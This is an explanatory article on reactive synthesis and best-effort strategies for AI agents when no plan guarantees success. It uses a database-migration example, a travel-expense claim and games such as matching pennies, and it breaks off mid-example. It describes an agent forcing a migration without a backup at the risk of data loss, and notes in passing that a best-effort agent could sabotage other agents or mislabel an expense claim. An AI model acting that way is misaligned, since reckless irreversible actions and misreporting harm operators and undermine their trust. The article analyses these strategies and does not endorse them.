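# What an AI agent should optimize when no strategy guarantees task success

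## What does it mean that no strategy guarantees success?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting, observing what happens and acting again. Many tasks depend on things outside the agent's control, such as a server that may be down or a person who may not reply. For some of these tasks, the agent has plans that work in some cases but none that works in every case. Decision theorists and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for choosing among such plans. The agent could choose a plan that no other plan beats in every case, protect itself against the worst case, keep its possible regret small, maximize its average result, or accept any result that is good enough. An agent will behave differently depending on which criterion it uses, and the choice matters most when a failed attempt does damage.

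Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, gives the problem a precise form. A designer writes down in a logical language what a program should achieve, and a synthesis tool constructs a program that achieves it. Reactive programs keep responding to inputs they do not control. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) mentions one product of such tools, an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, which is an industrial standard for communication between the parts of a chip. Any program a tool produces is correct by construction, but difficulty arises when the tool produces none.

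### The agent, the environment and the goal

A constructed example, which describes no real incident, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent must migrate a database to a new machine tonight, and the backup server is down. The agent reaches its goal if the database runs on the new machine by morning with all its data. It has three strategies:

- RETRY: try the backup server again, migrate only if it works, and otherwise report the problem to the operator.
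- STOP: report the problem at once.
- FORCE: migrate without a backup.

The agent's environment is everything the agent does not control. Here it could take three forms: the backup server returns, the server stays down and the disk is sound, or the server stays down and the disk is faulty. The agent cannot tell at the start which one it faces.

The theory treats the environment as a second player with its own strategies. This is a way to keep track of possibilities and doesn't imply that the environment has intentions. A history is the finite sequence of moves that the two players have made so far, such as "the agent called the backup server, and the server did not answer". A strategy is a complete rule that fixes the agent's next move after every possible history. RETRY, for example, is more than a list of steps because it contains an instruction for each answer the server might give. The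 environment's strategies are rules of the same kind. "The server stays down and the disk is faulty" is shorthand for a rule under which all calls to the server and all migrations onto the disk fail.

An enforcing strategy, which much of the literature calls a winning strategy, achieves the goal whatever the environment does. If the backup server were certain to return, RETRY would be an enforcing strategy.

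Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, put these ideas into symbols. Let *X* be the set of yes-or-no variables that the environment controls, and *Y* the set that the agent controls. In round *i* the environment first chooses which of its variables are true, *X*ᵢ, and the agent answers with *Y*ᵢ. The infinite sequence (*X*₀ ∪ *Y*₀)(*X*₁ ∪ *Y*₁)… is a trace, and a history is any finite beginning of a trace. An agent strategy σ is a function from each non-empty sequence of environment moves *X*₀*X*₁…*X*ⱼ to the agent's next move *Y*ⱼ. The agent's own earlier moves need no place in the input, because σ already determines them. An environment strategy γ maps each sequence of agent moves, including the empty one, to the environment's next move. One σ and one γ together produce exactly one trace, play(σ, γ). If φ is a formula that describes the goal, then:

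σ enforces φ if and only if play(σ, γ) satisfies φ for every γ.

φ is usually a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The migration goal would be "eventually migrated, and never lost". A variant called LTLf covers tasks that end. For such tasks, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) also requires an enforcing strategy to stop after finitely many steps against every environment.

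### Why a synthesis tool answers "unrealizable"

The classical synthesis problem is to find an enforcing strategy, one that guarantees the goal. The goal is realizable if such a strategy exists. Otherwise, the tool returns "unrealizable" and no strategy. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes this convention as all-or-nothing.

The standard computation for LTLf goals, as Cao and colleagues set it out, works backwards from success. The tool first translates the goal into a finite graph of situations and marks those in which the goal already holds. It then marks every situation in which the agent has some move that leads to a marked situation however the environment replies. It repeats this step until no new marks appear:

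Win₀ = the situations in which the goal holds

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ together with every situation from which some agent move leads into Winᵢ for all environment moves

If the starting situation ends up marked, the moves the tool found along the way form an enforcing strategy. Otherwise, no such strategy exists.

In the migration example, the tool would mark the situation where the backup server works again, because migrating with a backup then succeeds. It would not mark the start, because the server may still not respond after a retry, the disk may fail during a forced migration, and sending a report ends the attempt. The goal is therefore unrealizable. A single environment shows this, since all three strategies fail when the server stays down and the disk is faulty.

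An environment strategy that defeats every agent strategy in this way is called a counter-strategy. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines the term for a fragment of LTL whose synthesis problems take comparatively little computation to solve. Some tools return a counter-strategy when they find no enforcing strategy, which helps a designer see what went wrong. The designer can then demand less of the program or add an assumption about the environment. But a counter-strategy is a plan for the environment, so it doesn't give an agent that already has its task a plan to follow.

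"Unrealizable" is also a weaker verdict than "impossible". Kress-Gazit and Torfah separate goals that contradict themselves from goals that merely lack a guarantee, and they illustrate the latter with an arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it may grant requests only while an outside signal is on. No arbiter can guarantee this, because the signal may stay off forever. Whenever the signal does come on, though, the arbiter can simply issue the grant. The difference lies in how many environments a strategy has to succeed against:

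- The goal is enforceable if some σ succeeds against every γ.
- The goal is achievable with cooperation if some σ succeeds against some γ.

A task that is worth attempting even though no strategy guarantees success, such as the migration, passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one.

Even if no strategy guarantees success at the start of a task, one may become available later. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean room A and, if possible, also deliver package B. At first the robot may be able to guarantee only the cleaning, but a favourable event can then allow it to guarantee the delivery too. Similarly, if the backup server came back, the agent would be able to guarantee the migration.

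Classical synthesis ignores such openings. Faella (2008) points out in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* that the classical definition of a good strategy constrains the agent only where it can guarantee victory. From any other starting point, all strategies count as equivalent. By that standard, RETRY, STOP and FORCE are equally good, although one can destroy the database and another never attempts the task.

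### Why giving up is often a mistake

The first of Faella's two reasons for wanting something better is that the environment may not be hostile. Computer scientists often model a system as a game only to separate what a program controls from what it does not, as with an operating system's scheduler and the applications it schedules. The applications are not designed to defeat the scheduler, and their behaviour may be close to random or even helpful.

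*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot that must build an arch out of blocks in a workplace it shares with a human. The human can always take the arch apart, so no strategy guarantees success and standard synthesis returns no strategy. But the robot may still succeed, because the human may well cooperate or may fail to interfere effectively. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example from air-traffic control. A flight control system can guarantee its timing as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. With more planes the guarantee may no longer hold, but the system might still handle far more than 100 if they do not all signal an emergency at the same moment.

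These illustrations do not measure how often real environments cooperate. Cao and colleagues write that real environments are rarely fully adversarial, which is easy to accept for disks and servers but less safe to assume for an agent whose inputs come partly from an attacker. For that agent, classical synthesis may be about right to assume an adversarial environment.

Faella's other reason, which applies even to a hostile environment, is that the model may contain moves the real environment cannot make. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, describe another arbiter, which serves two clients. It must never let both use the resource at once, and it must eventually grant every request. It must also leave a grant in place as long as the client still needs the resource and will release it later. When a client holds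 the resource for a very long time, the arbiter has to wait if the client is slow, but has to take the resource back if the client has crashed, since otherwise the other client would wait forever. The arbiter cannot tell a slow client from a crashed one, so the goal is unrealizable.

No strategy guarantees the goal because a client can hold its request for any length of time before releasing it. Dimitrova and colleagues restrict the inputs to sequences that eventually repeat, and they set a bound *k* on the combined length of the opening stretch and one round of the repeating pattern. A client that has held its request for *k* steps in a row has held it through a whole round and will never release it, so the arbiter can safely take the resource back. With this restriction, the goal is realizable for any *k*.

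Better knowledge of the environment can thus provide a guarantee where there was none, but not always. Aminof and colleagues let the designer state an environment assumption, a formula that limits which environment strategies count, and they must still say what the agent should do when no strategy guarantees the goal even under that assumption. The migration is such a case, because servers go down and disks fail, and an assumption that excluded both would only hide the problem.

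### Risk and ignorance

As Aminof and colleagues stress, a logical description specifies which environment behaviours are possible, but not their probabilities or the value of the outcomes. It therefore does not support the claim that the faulty disk is unlikely.

Economists have long distinguished between known and unknown probabilities. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, illustrates risk with European roulette, where a player knows that the ball lands on number 5 with probability 1/37. Someone betting on a football match, by contrast, can list the possible results but does not know the chance that a key player gets hurt. Economists call this "uncertainty", a word that also covers partial knowledge of the probabilities. Decision theorists usually use the term "ignorance"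 when the agent knows the possibilities but has no information about their probabilities.

The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* observes that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, and that treating a real decision as one under risk is a simplification. That simplification is often sensible. In Stefánsson's example, a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients can reasonably act as if the chance of success were 99%. An agent with years of records about the backup server could do the same, but one that first uses the server tonight has only the list of three environments.

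Even that list may be incomplete, because some possibilities may not have occurred to anyone. Stefánsson calls this "unawareness" and cites solar geo-engineering as a likely case. The migration example assumes that the three environments are the only ones.

### What the outcomes are worth

Calling the night a success or a failure does not describe it well enough, because some failures are much worse than others. The payoffs below are part of the constructed example.

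| Strategy | Backup returns | Backup stays down, disk sound | Backup stays down, disk faulty | Where the migration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY | 10 | 1 | 1 | First environment |
| STOP | 2 | 2 | 2 | Nowhere |
| FORCE | 10 | 8 | −100 | First and second environments |

A migration with a backup is worth 10. FORCE also scores 10 in the first environment, where the server returns in time to hold a copy. In the second it scores 8, because the database has moved but has no backup overnight. An immediate report is worth 2, since the operator can start making other arrangements, and a report after a failed retry is worth 1. Losing data scores −100. An agent could also retry first and force the migration if the retry fails, but the table omits this strategy because it would do no better than FORCE in these three environments.

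If a designer writes the goal only as "eventually migrated, and never lost", the last column shows all that the goal specifies. A prompt report and a destroyed database both count as failures under that goal, even though their payoffs differ.

An agent in this position can err by being reckless or by giving up needlessly. It is reckless if it accepts serious harm in some environments for a better chance of completing the task, as FORCE does with the data. It gives up needlessly if it abandons the task when it could have kept a chance of success with little or no loss. STOP could be said to do this, because it forgoes the 10 points a retry would earn if the server returned, when a failed retry would lose only one point. A criterion must specify how small the loss has to be for giving up to count as needless.

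The two errors resemble a pair that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in decisions about danger. One is acting as if there is a danger when there isn't, and the other is acting as if there is no danger when there is. When an aircraft engine may be defective, delaying a sound plane is clearly better than flying a broken one. People disagree about how to weigh the two errors for other hazards, such as chemicals with uncertain health effects.

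The outcome on a given night does not settle whether the agent chose well. The encyclopedia gives the case of someone who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport. The transport crosses safely, but most people would still call the decision wrong. FORCE is likewise a gamble with the data even when the disk proves sound, so a criterion has to judge a strategy by its whole row in the table. Avoiding only one of the errors is easy, since an agent can avoid recklessness by always reporting at once, or avoid giving up by always forcing the task through.

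## What does it mean for an agent to do its best?

An agent that cannot guarantee success can still avoid strategies that are needlessly worse than others. Suppose one strategy succeeds in every environment where a second one succeeds, and also in some environment where the second fails. Using the second gives up a chance of success for no benefit. Game theorists and computer scientists base their definition of doing one's best on this comparison, which requires no probabilities.

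### When one strategy dominates another

Let Γ be the set of environment strategies that the agent takes into account. For an agent strategy σ, let S(σ) be the set of those environment strategies against which σ achieves the goal φ:

S(σ) = {γ in Γ : play(σ, γ) satisfies φ}

Two strategies then compare as follows:

- σ₁ does at least as well as σ₂ if S(σ₂) ⊆ S(σ₁).
- σ₁ dominates σ₂ if S(σ₂) ⊊ S(σ₁), so that σ₁ also succeeds somewhere σ₂ fails.

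Without an environment assumption, Γ contains every environment strategy. Under an assumption *E*, Γ contains only the strategies that enforce *E*, meaning that *E* holds whatever the agent does. At least one such strategy must exist, since otherwise Γ would be empty.

An assumption about the environment can settle a choice that the goal leaves open. Aminof and colleagues consider two strategies and two environments, where each strategy succeeds against a different environment and fails against the other. Neither strategy dominates the other, so the agent cannot rank them without knowing which environment matters more. If only one of the environments satisfies the assumption, the agent should pick the strategy that succeeds against it.

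Whether one strategy dominates another depends on what the designer counts as an outcome. In the migration example, FORCE succeeds wherever RETRY or STOP does and in one more environment, so it dominates both if only success counts. If the agent instead compares payoffs in each environment, FORCE scores below RETRY when the disk is faulty, and RETRY scores below STOP whenever the server stays down, so none of the three dominates another.

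### Enforcing, dominant and non-dominated strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023), in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, use these sets to separate three grades of strategy:

- σ is enforcing if S(σ) = Γ. It succeeds against all environments.
- σ is dominant if S(σ′) ⊆ S(σ) for every strategy σ′. It succeeds against the maximum set of environments.
- σ is non-dominated if S(σ) ⊊ S(σ′) holds for no strategy σ′. It succeeds against a maximal set of environments.

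A maximum set contains every other strategy's set, while a maximal set is one that no other set strictly contains. There can therefore be several maximal sets, which may overlap partly or not at all.

Every enforcing strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is non-dominated. The converses also hold whenever a strategy of the stronger kind exists. If an enforcing strategy exists, it succeeds everywhere, so any dominant strategy must too, which makes it enforcing. If a dominant strategy exists, it succeeds wherever a given non-dominated strategy does. The non-dominated strategy must then succeed in all the same cases, since otherwise it would be dominated, so it is dominant as well. A designer can therefore always ask for a non-dominated strategy, and it will guarantee success if any strategy can.

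Aminof and colleagues explain the difference in terms of outcomes and decisions. An enforcing strategy secures the best outcome imaginable, and a dominant one secures the best outcome possible in whichever environment the agent meets. An agent that uses a non-dominated strategy has made the best decision it could before knowing the environment, but it may still regret the result. Two dominant strategies succeed in exactly the same environments, so it doesn't matter which one the agent uses. If two non-dominated strategies differ in where they succeed, each succeeds somewhere the other fails, and the agent must choose between them without knowing which kind of environment it will meet.

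An environment is hopeless if it follows a counter-strategy, which defeats every agent strategy, and hopeful otherwise. A strategy is dominant exactly when it succeeds against every hopeful environment. In the migration example, the faulty disk is hopeless and the other two environments are hopeful. FORCE succeeds in both of those, so it is dominant and not merely non-dominated.

### Matching pennies and the vacuum cleaner

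A version of the game of matching pennies shows how a dominant strategy can fail to exist. The agent picks true or false, the environment then picks true or false, and the agent succeeds if the two match. There are infinitely many agent strategies on paper, but they differ in only one way that matters, the agent's first pick. The environment can respond to that pick in four ways:

| Environment's rule | Agent picks true | Agent picks false |
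|---|---|---|
| Always pick true | Success | Failure |
| Always pick false | Failure | Success |
| Copy the agent | Success | Success |
| Pick the opposite | Failure | Failure |

The last row rules out an enforcing strategy. In the first two rows, each pick succeeds where the other fails, so neither dominates the other. No strategy is therefore dominant, and every agent strategy is non-dominated. An agent that picks at random in this game is doing its best, and the criterion can't be used to choose between the picks.

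Aminof and colleagues' other example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that cleans rooms A and B. In each step, the environment may dirty one or both rooms, and the robot sees the dirt and then cleans one room. The goal is to clean all dirt in the same step it appears. The robot cannot guarantee this, because the environment may dirty both rooms at once. Aminof and colleagues propose the rule "clean A if it is dirty, otherwise clean B" as a dominant strategy, because it picks the right room whenever only one is dirty, and the robot fails whichever room it cleans when both are.

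The rule is not quite dominant in the paper's example, because the environment may also leave both rooms clean and then react to what the robot does. Suppose the environment adds no dirt in the first step. If the robot cleans A in that step, the environment never adds any dirt, but if the robot cleans B, the environment dirties both rooms in the next step. The proposed rule cleans B and fails, while a robot that started with A would have succeeded. The example works if the designer assumes that at least one room gets dirty in every step. Only one move at each step then keeps the goal achievable, so the rule succeeds against every hopeful environment, although it still does not enforce the goal.

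Dominant strategies that don't enforce the goal are rare when the designer makes no assumption about the environment. Aminof and colleagues prove that such a strategy can exist only if some fixed sequence of environment moves defeats every agent strategy. Suppose σ is dominant but doesn't enforce the goal. By the hierarchy, no strategy enforces it, and for goals of this kind the environment then has a counter-strategy. Playing the counter-strategy against σ produces a sequence of environment moves that defeats σ. If the environment repeats those moves regardless of what the agent does, every other strategy fails too, because σ is dominant. In many tasks no such sequence exists, so an agent that can't enforce the goal can have at best a non-dominated strategy.

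### Checking a strategy one history at a time

Comparing a strategy with all its rivals in all environments would be hopeless in practice. An equivalent test looks at one history at a time. Given a history *h* that σ can reach, consider the environments in Γ that are consistent with *h*. Aminof and colleagues define the value of σ at *h* as:

- val(σ, *h*) = 1 (winning) if σ achieves the goal against all of them;
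- val(σ, *h*) = −1 (losing) if σ achieves it against none of them;
- val(σ, *h*) = 0 (pending) otherwise.

The value of the history itself, val(*h*), is the highest value that any agent strategy has there. The test is then:

σ is non-dominated if and only if val(σ, *h*) = val(*h*) for every history *h* that σ can reach and at which the agent is to move.

At a winning history, the agent must follow a strategy that guarantees success. At a pending history, it must follow a strategy that will succeed in at least one environment. At a losing history, it may do anything.

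RETRY fails this test. After the agent has called the backup server and received no answer, the goal is still pending, because a forced migration would succeed on a sound disk. RETRY sends a report at that point, so its value is −1 when 0 is available. STOP makes the same mistake at the start. A strategy that retries and then forces the migration passes the test, and it succeeds in the same two environments as FORCE.

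The values also show whether a dominant strategy exists. For one to exist, every history that the agent has not already won must have at most one move that leads to a pending position. In matching pennies, both of the agent's moves lead to pending positions, so there is no dominant strategy.

The three values (winning, pending and losing) are enough here because the environment either lets a strategy succeed or does not. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers agents that know the probability of each event only within bounds. For these agents, the three values are enough when each probability could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, but too coarse when the bounds are narrower.

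### Winning where possible, and otherwise with help

Faella had stated much the same test in the language of games on graphs, for the case without an assumption. A strategy is admissible, his word for non-dominated, exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. From every history it can reach at which the agent can guarantee success, it does guarantee success.
2. From every history it can reach at which the two players could achieve the goal together, it succeeds against at least one strategy of the environment.

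The proof shows that a strategy violating either condition is dominated. If σ\* violates the first condition, it can reach a history *h* from which some strategy guarantees success, yet σ\* still fails against some environment. A new strategy that follows σ\* until *h* and a winning strategy afterward behaves exactly like σ\* if *h* never occurs and always succeeds if it does, so it dominates σ\*. If σ\* violates the second condition, it is certain to fail after *h* although success was still possible. Switching after *h* to a strategy that can succeed does no worse in any environment and succeeds in at least one where σ\* fails.

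For the other direction, suppose σ\* meets both conditions and a rival σ succeeds against some environment where σ\* fails. The two runs first differ at a decision by the agent after some shared history *h*. The agent cannot guarantee success from *h*, because σ\* would then have succeeded. But σ did succeed from *h*, so success is possible if the environment cooperates, and σ\* can therefore also succeed after its own move if the environment cooperates. We can now construct a new environment that behaves as before up to *h*, then defeats the agent if it makes σ's move and cooperates if it makes σ\*'s move. σ\* succeeds in this environment and σ fails, so σ does not dominate σ\*.

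The second half depends on an environment that can respond badly to one move and well to another. Such an environment also breaks the vacuum-cleaner rule in idle steps. Other researchers have restricted the comparison to environments that follow a fixed sequence of moves whatever the agent does. Aminof and colleagues trace this version to work by Damm and Finkbeiner on "remorse-free" strategies and by Almagor and Kupferman on "good-enough" synthesis. They call the restriction severe and say it leads to different results. The restriction may suit weather or a failing disk, but it leaves out a server that slows down after repeated requests or a person who stops answering.

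### Faella's comparison with other criteria

Faella arrived at non-dominated strategies by testing several definitions of a good strategy on positions from which the player cannot force a win. One candidate keeps only the first of the two conditions, that the player take a guaranteed win whenever one becomes available. This improves on the classical definition, which allows any strategy from these positions, but it doesn't constrain the player if no guarantee ever appears. In one of his games, the player must return to a certain state infinitely often. From that state, the player can either give up for good or pass the move to an opponent, who may or may not return the play to that state. Returning never leads to a guaranteed win, so both choices meet the condition, even though it is plainly better to keep trying.

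A second candidate assumes that the opponent chooses each move at random with equal probability, and maximizes the probability of success. In the same game, this criterion also fails to distinguish trying from giving up. A random opponent will eventually refuse to send the play back, so the probability of returning infinitely often is 0 whether or not the player keeps trying. Dominance does distinguish them, because a player who keeps trying succeeds against an opponent who always cooperates. In another game, two routes both reach a target with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only the direct route reaches it against every opponent. A player who maximizes this probability might take the route that a hostile opponent can block. Faella rejects the criterion for that reason, but says some applications might use it as a supplement at histories where the player cannot guarantee a win.

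He favours admissibility because it passes these tests, makes no assumption about how the opponent behaves, and can be computed efficiently for many common goals. It also leaves many strategies unranked, which he considers an advantage because a designer can then use an additional goal to choose among them.

Choosing strategies by dominance also has drawbacks. In one of Faella's games, two strategies are both non-dominated, but only one achieves the best possible probability of winning against a random opponent, which is ½. A player with good reason to expect random moves would prefer that strategy, but the dominance criterion doesn't take this expectation into account. Non-dominated strategies can also need more memory than winning ones. Faella gives a game in which the player has to visit a marked state at least twice, and the right move at one junction depends on how many visits the player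 has already made. A player with one visit should take a route that guarantees exactly one more, while a player with none should take a different route, which can provide two if the opponent helps.

### Why there is always something to choose

Any finite set of strategies contains at least one that is non-dominated, but an infinite set could contain an endless chain in which each strategy dominates the one before it and none is best. *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information* (Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues, 2017) recounts Berwanger's 2007 proof that, in games where each player sees all moves and either wins or loses, every player has a non-dominated strategy and every dominated strategy is dominated by a non-dominated one.

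The test by histories makes the first of these results less surprising, because it suggests a way to build such a strategy:

1. At a winning history, adopt a strategy that guarantees the goal and keep to it.
2. At a pending history, choose one complete run that achieves the goal, and play the agent's part of it for as long as the environment plays its own part.
3. If the environment departs from that run, start again from the new history.

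At every pending history, some environment then completes the chosen run, so the agent never gives up a remaining chance of success. Keeping to the plan matters because an agent that chose a new plan at every step could postpone the decisive action forever and never succeed, even though success remained possible throughout.

The result fails if the agent cannot see what the environment has done. Brenguier and colleagues describe a game in which, in effect, the opponent makes a hidden move at a time of its choosing, and the player can act only once and wins only by acting after that move. Waiting one round longer is never worse, and it is better if the opponent moves in exactly that round. Every strategy that eventually acts is therefore dominated by one that waits longer, and waiting forever is also dominated because it never wins. A deadline removes the difficulty, since non-dominated strategies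 always exist in games of finite length. They also exist, even with hidden moves, when the agent's goal is only to keep something bad from ever happening.

When payoffs are numerical, non-dominated strategies may not exist. However, Brenguier and colleagues report that players always have them in games where some strategy attains the best worst-case result and some combination of strategies attains the best cooperative result.

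### When a better assumption makes a strategy worse

Enforcing and dominant strategies remain so when the agent learns more about its environment. An enforcing strategy succeeds against every environment in Γ, and a dominant strategy succeeds against every hopeful one. If a tighter assumption removes some of these environments, the strategy still succeeds against the rest. A non-dominated strategy may lose its status, because the assumption may remove the environments that justified it.

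Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*, illustrate this with a driver halfway up a snowy road. The driver wants to reach a destination at the top and has no snow tires on, but could go back home and fit them. The driver has three strategies: press on regardless, go home for the tires first, or drive forward until the first slip and then go home for the tires. The paper compares them under three assumptions, each of which allows more environments than the one before:

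| Assumption | Press on | Tires first | Turn back after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car never slips | Enforcing | Enforcing | Enforcing |
| Without snow tires the car may slip, and driving forward again after a slip leaves it stuck forever | Dominated | Non-dominated | Non-dominated |
| Without snow tires the car may slip, and it may or may not get stuck | Non-dominated | Non-dominated | Non-dominated |

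Under the loosest assumption, a driver who presses on after a slip may still get through. Under the middle assumption, pressing on after a slip is certain to fail but turning back may still work, so the strategy of turning back dominates. If the designer tightens the assumption once more, so that the car never slips, pressing on becomes a good strategy again.

A designer who is unsure which assumption is right does not have to pick one. Aminof and colleagues prove that when the assumptions form a chain like this, from narrowest to widest, some strategy is non-dominated under all of them. To find all such strategies, the designer starts with those that are non-dominated under the narrowest assumption, keeps the ones that are also non-dominated under the next, and so on. On the snowy road, fetching the tires first is non-dominated under every assumption.

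Each assumption in the chain can contribute something of its own. In another example, a drone responds to a chemical leak in one of three warehouses. It can carry either 200 kg of neutralizer, enough for 2,000 kg of the chemical, or 100 kg each of neutralizer and fire extinguisher.

- Under normal conditions there is no fire, and the primary warehouse holds up to 2,000 kg, the secondary up to 1,000 kg and the tertiary up to 500 kg. Only the primary warehouse forces a choice, since it may need the full load of neutralizer.
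- If fire is also possible in the primary and secondary warehouses, the drone should take the extinguisher to the secondary one, where 100 kg of neutralizer is enough.
- If someone may also have broken the rules and stored up to 2,000 kg in the secondary or tertiary warehouse, the drone should take the full load of neutralizer to the tertiary one, where nothing can burn.

Only one plan satisfies all three assumptions, and no single assumption would have identified it.

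For the simplest chain, with expected behaviour and a wider set of exceptional behaviour, *Synthesizing strategies under expected and exceptional environment behaviors* proves that an agent that can guarantee its goal under expected conditions can keep that guarantee and still do its best under the exceptional ones. When assumptions contradict each other, a single strategy may not be able to do its best under all of them. In matching pennies, for example, no strategy does its best both for an opponent who will pick true and for one who will pick false.

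### When the environment has goals of its own

So far the agent has treated every environment in Γ as equally worth preparing for. But if the environment consists of other agents with known goals, some of their strategies are much less plausible than others. If a designer required the agent to succeed only when the other agents achieve their goals, it could meet that requirement by sabotaging them, because it doesn't have to succeed when they fail.

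In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) instead propose that each agent assume the others avoid dominated strategies. Each agent then looks for a non-dominated strategy that succeeds against all non-dominated strategies of the others. In their example, a scheduler must grant requests for two tasks, each by its own deadline and never both at once. The device driver that sends the requests must keep sending new ones, but must not repeat a request before the scheduler has granted it. No scheduler can guarantee its goal against a driver that constantly requests both tasks. But such a driver also violates its own goal, which it could have achieved with some cooperation from the scheduler, so its strategy is dominated. Against drivers with non-dominated strategies, the scheduler has a strategy that always succeeds.

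If every agent finds a strategy of this kind, they all achieve their goals. They don't have to agree on a joint plan, because any combination of such strategies works. Solutions based on Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone, generally require the players to settle on one particular combination. The proposal's weak point is its assumption, because a faulty or badly designed driver may well play a dominated strategy, which the guarantee does not cover.

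Two recent papers apply these ideas to AI agents. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) models agentic AI as a group of autonomous agents, each with an LTL goal and assumptions about the others' strategies. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out a company's procedures together. If each agent insists on a guaranteed win given what the others may do, there may be no consistent set of assumptions, or many with no clear way to choose. If each agent only does its best and expects the same of the others, there is a single solution that leaves all agents as much freedom as possible. A designer can compute it by repeatedly removing dominated strategies, since removing one agent's strategies can make another's dominated.

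Their example is a travel expense claim. A traveller marks a trip as customer-facing, which sends the claim to an expense handler who checks the documents, or as internal, which sends it to a manager who may approve or deny it. The traveller wants approval. If the traveller assumes that the manager denies everything and that the handler returns badly documented claims for correction, only the customer-facing route can guarantee approval. If the traveller assumes only that the others do their best for their own goals, the handler can meet its goal by denying a badly documented claim, so the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler and the rest to the manager. The process cannot verify what kind of trip it was, and the traveller's only goal is approval, so doing its best can include mislabelling a trip.

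## How is a non-dominated strategy computed, and at what cost?

A non-dominated strategy guarantees success from every history where that is possible, and from other histories it acts in a way that may still succeed. A program can't compute the right action for each history separately, because a task without a deadline has infinitely many histories. Aminof and colleagues solved this in *Best-Effort Synthesis* by sorting histories into finitely many groups.

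The algorithm translates the goal into an automaton, a finite graph of situations. The automaton reads a run round by round and is always in exactly one situation, which records whatever still matters about the past. If the goal is to visit a room twice, for example, the situation includes the number of visits so far. The agent then needs only one rule for each situation.

### Two games on one graph

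Without an assumption about the environment, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Translate the goal into an automaton.
2. Solve the hostile game. Find the set *W* of situations from which the agent can guarantee the goal, and a move for each that keeps the guarantee.
3. Solve the cooperative game on the same graph. Find the set *C* of situations from which the two players could achieve the goal together, and a move for each that works towards it.
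4. In *W*, play the moves from the hostile game. In the rest of *C*, play the moves from the cooperative game. Anywhere else, play any legal move.

For tasks that end, the hostile game is the backward marking that classical synthesis uses. The cooperative game relaxes it by asking only that at least one environment reply lead to a marked situation:

Coop₀ = the situations in which the goal holds

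Coopᵢ₊₁ = Coopᵢ together with every situation from which some agent move leads into Coopᵢ for at least one environment move

The database migration, modeled as a game, has five situations. This version allows one retry, and the server and the disk may behave in any way the table permits.

| Situation | Agent's move | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Retry the server | Ready or silent |
| Start | Force the migration | Done or over |
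| Start | Report | Over |
| Ready (the server answered) | Migrate with a backup | Done |
| Silent (the server did not answer) | Force the migration | Done or over |
| Silent (the server did not answer) | Report | Over |

"Done" is success, and "over" means that the agent has lost the data or handed the task back.

The hostile game starts by marking "done". In the next round it marks "ready", because migrating with a backup can only lead to "done". It then stops. A retry from the start may end in silence, and a forced migration may end in "over", so neither "start" nor "silent" qualifies. The cooperative game also starts from "done", but its next round marks "ready", "silent" and "start" together, since a forced migration may succeed. It never marks "over". The combined strategy is:

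| Situation | Guaranteed? | Possible with cooperation? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes | Force the migration |
| Ready | Yes | Yes | Migrate with a backup |
| Silent | No | Yes | Force the migration |
| Over | No | No | Anything |

The agent therefore forces the migration at once and never reaches "ready". Retrying first and forcing the migration only after a silence would also be non-dominated. The marking procedure selects the immediate forced migration because it can succeed in one step while a retry needs at least two, but the definition of a non-dominated strategy does not require the shorter route.

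If the operator knows that the disk is faulty, a forced migration can lead only to "over". The cooperative game then marks "ready" in its first round and "start" in its second, because a retry can lead from "start" to "ready". The agent therefore retries, and if the server responds, it migrates with a backup. If the server does not respond, the agent can no longer succeed, and the algorithm allows any legal move.

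### Adding an assumption about the environment

An assumption *E* makes the algorithm longer. It builds one graph that keeps track of both *E* and the goal φ, and then works as follows:

1. In the hostile game, the agent must guarantee *E* → φ, meaning that either the goal holds or the environment breaks the assumption.
2. The algorithm finds the situations from which the environment can keep *E* true whatever the agent does. It removes every environment move after which the agent could lead the play out of this region.
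3. In the cooperative game on what remains, the two players try to achieve *E* ∧ φ, so that the assumption and the goal both hold.

The removal is necessary because a run can satisfy the assumption by luck. This happens when the environment makes a move that lets the agent break *E*, but the agent doesn't. No environment strategy that enforces *E* would make that move, so the agent shouldn't plan for it.

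Making *E* → φ the goal and dropping the assumption works for enforcing strategies but not for non-dominated ones. Aminof and colleagues show this with the droid C-3PO from *Star Wars*, who loads boxes at a space port and wants to avoid being scrapped until someone rescues him. Under its rules, which are part of the assumption, the port scraps any droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting or has not finished when the ship leaves. C-3PO should clearly keep loading.

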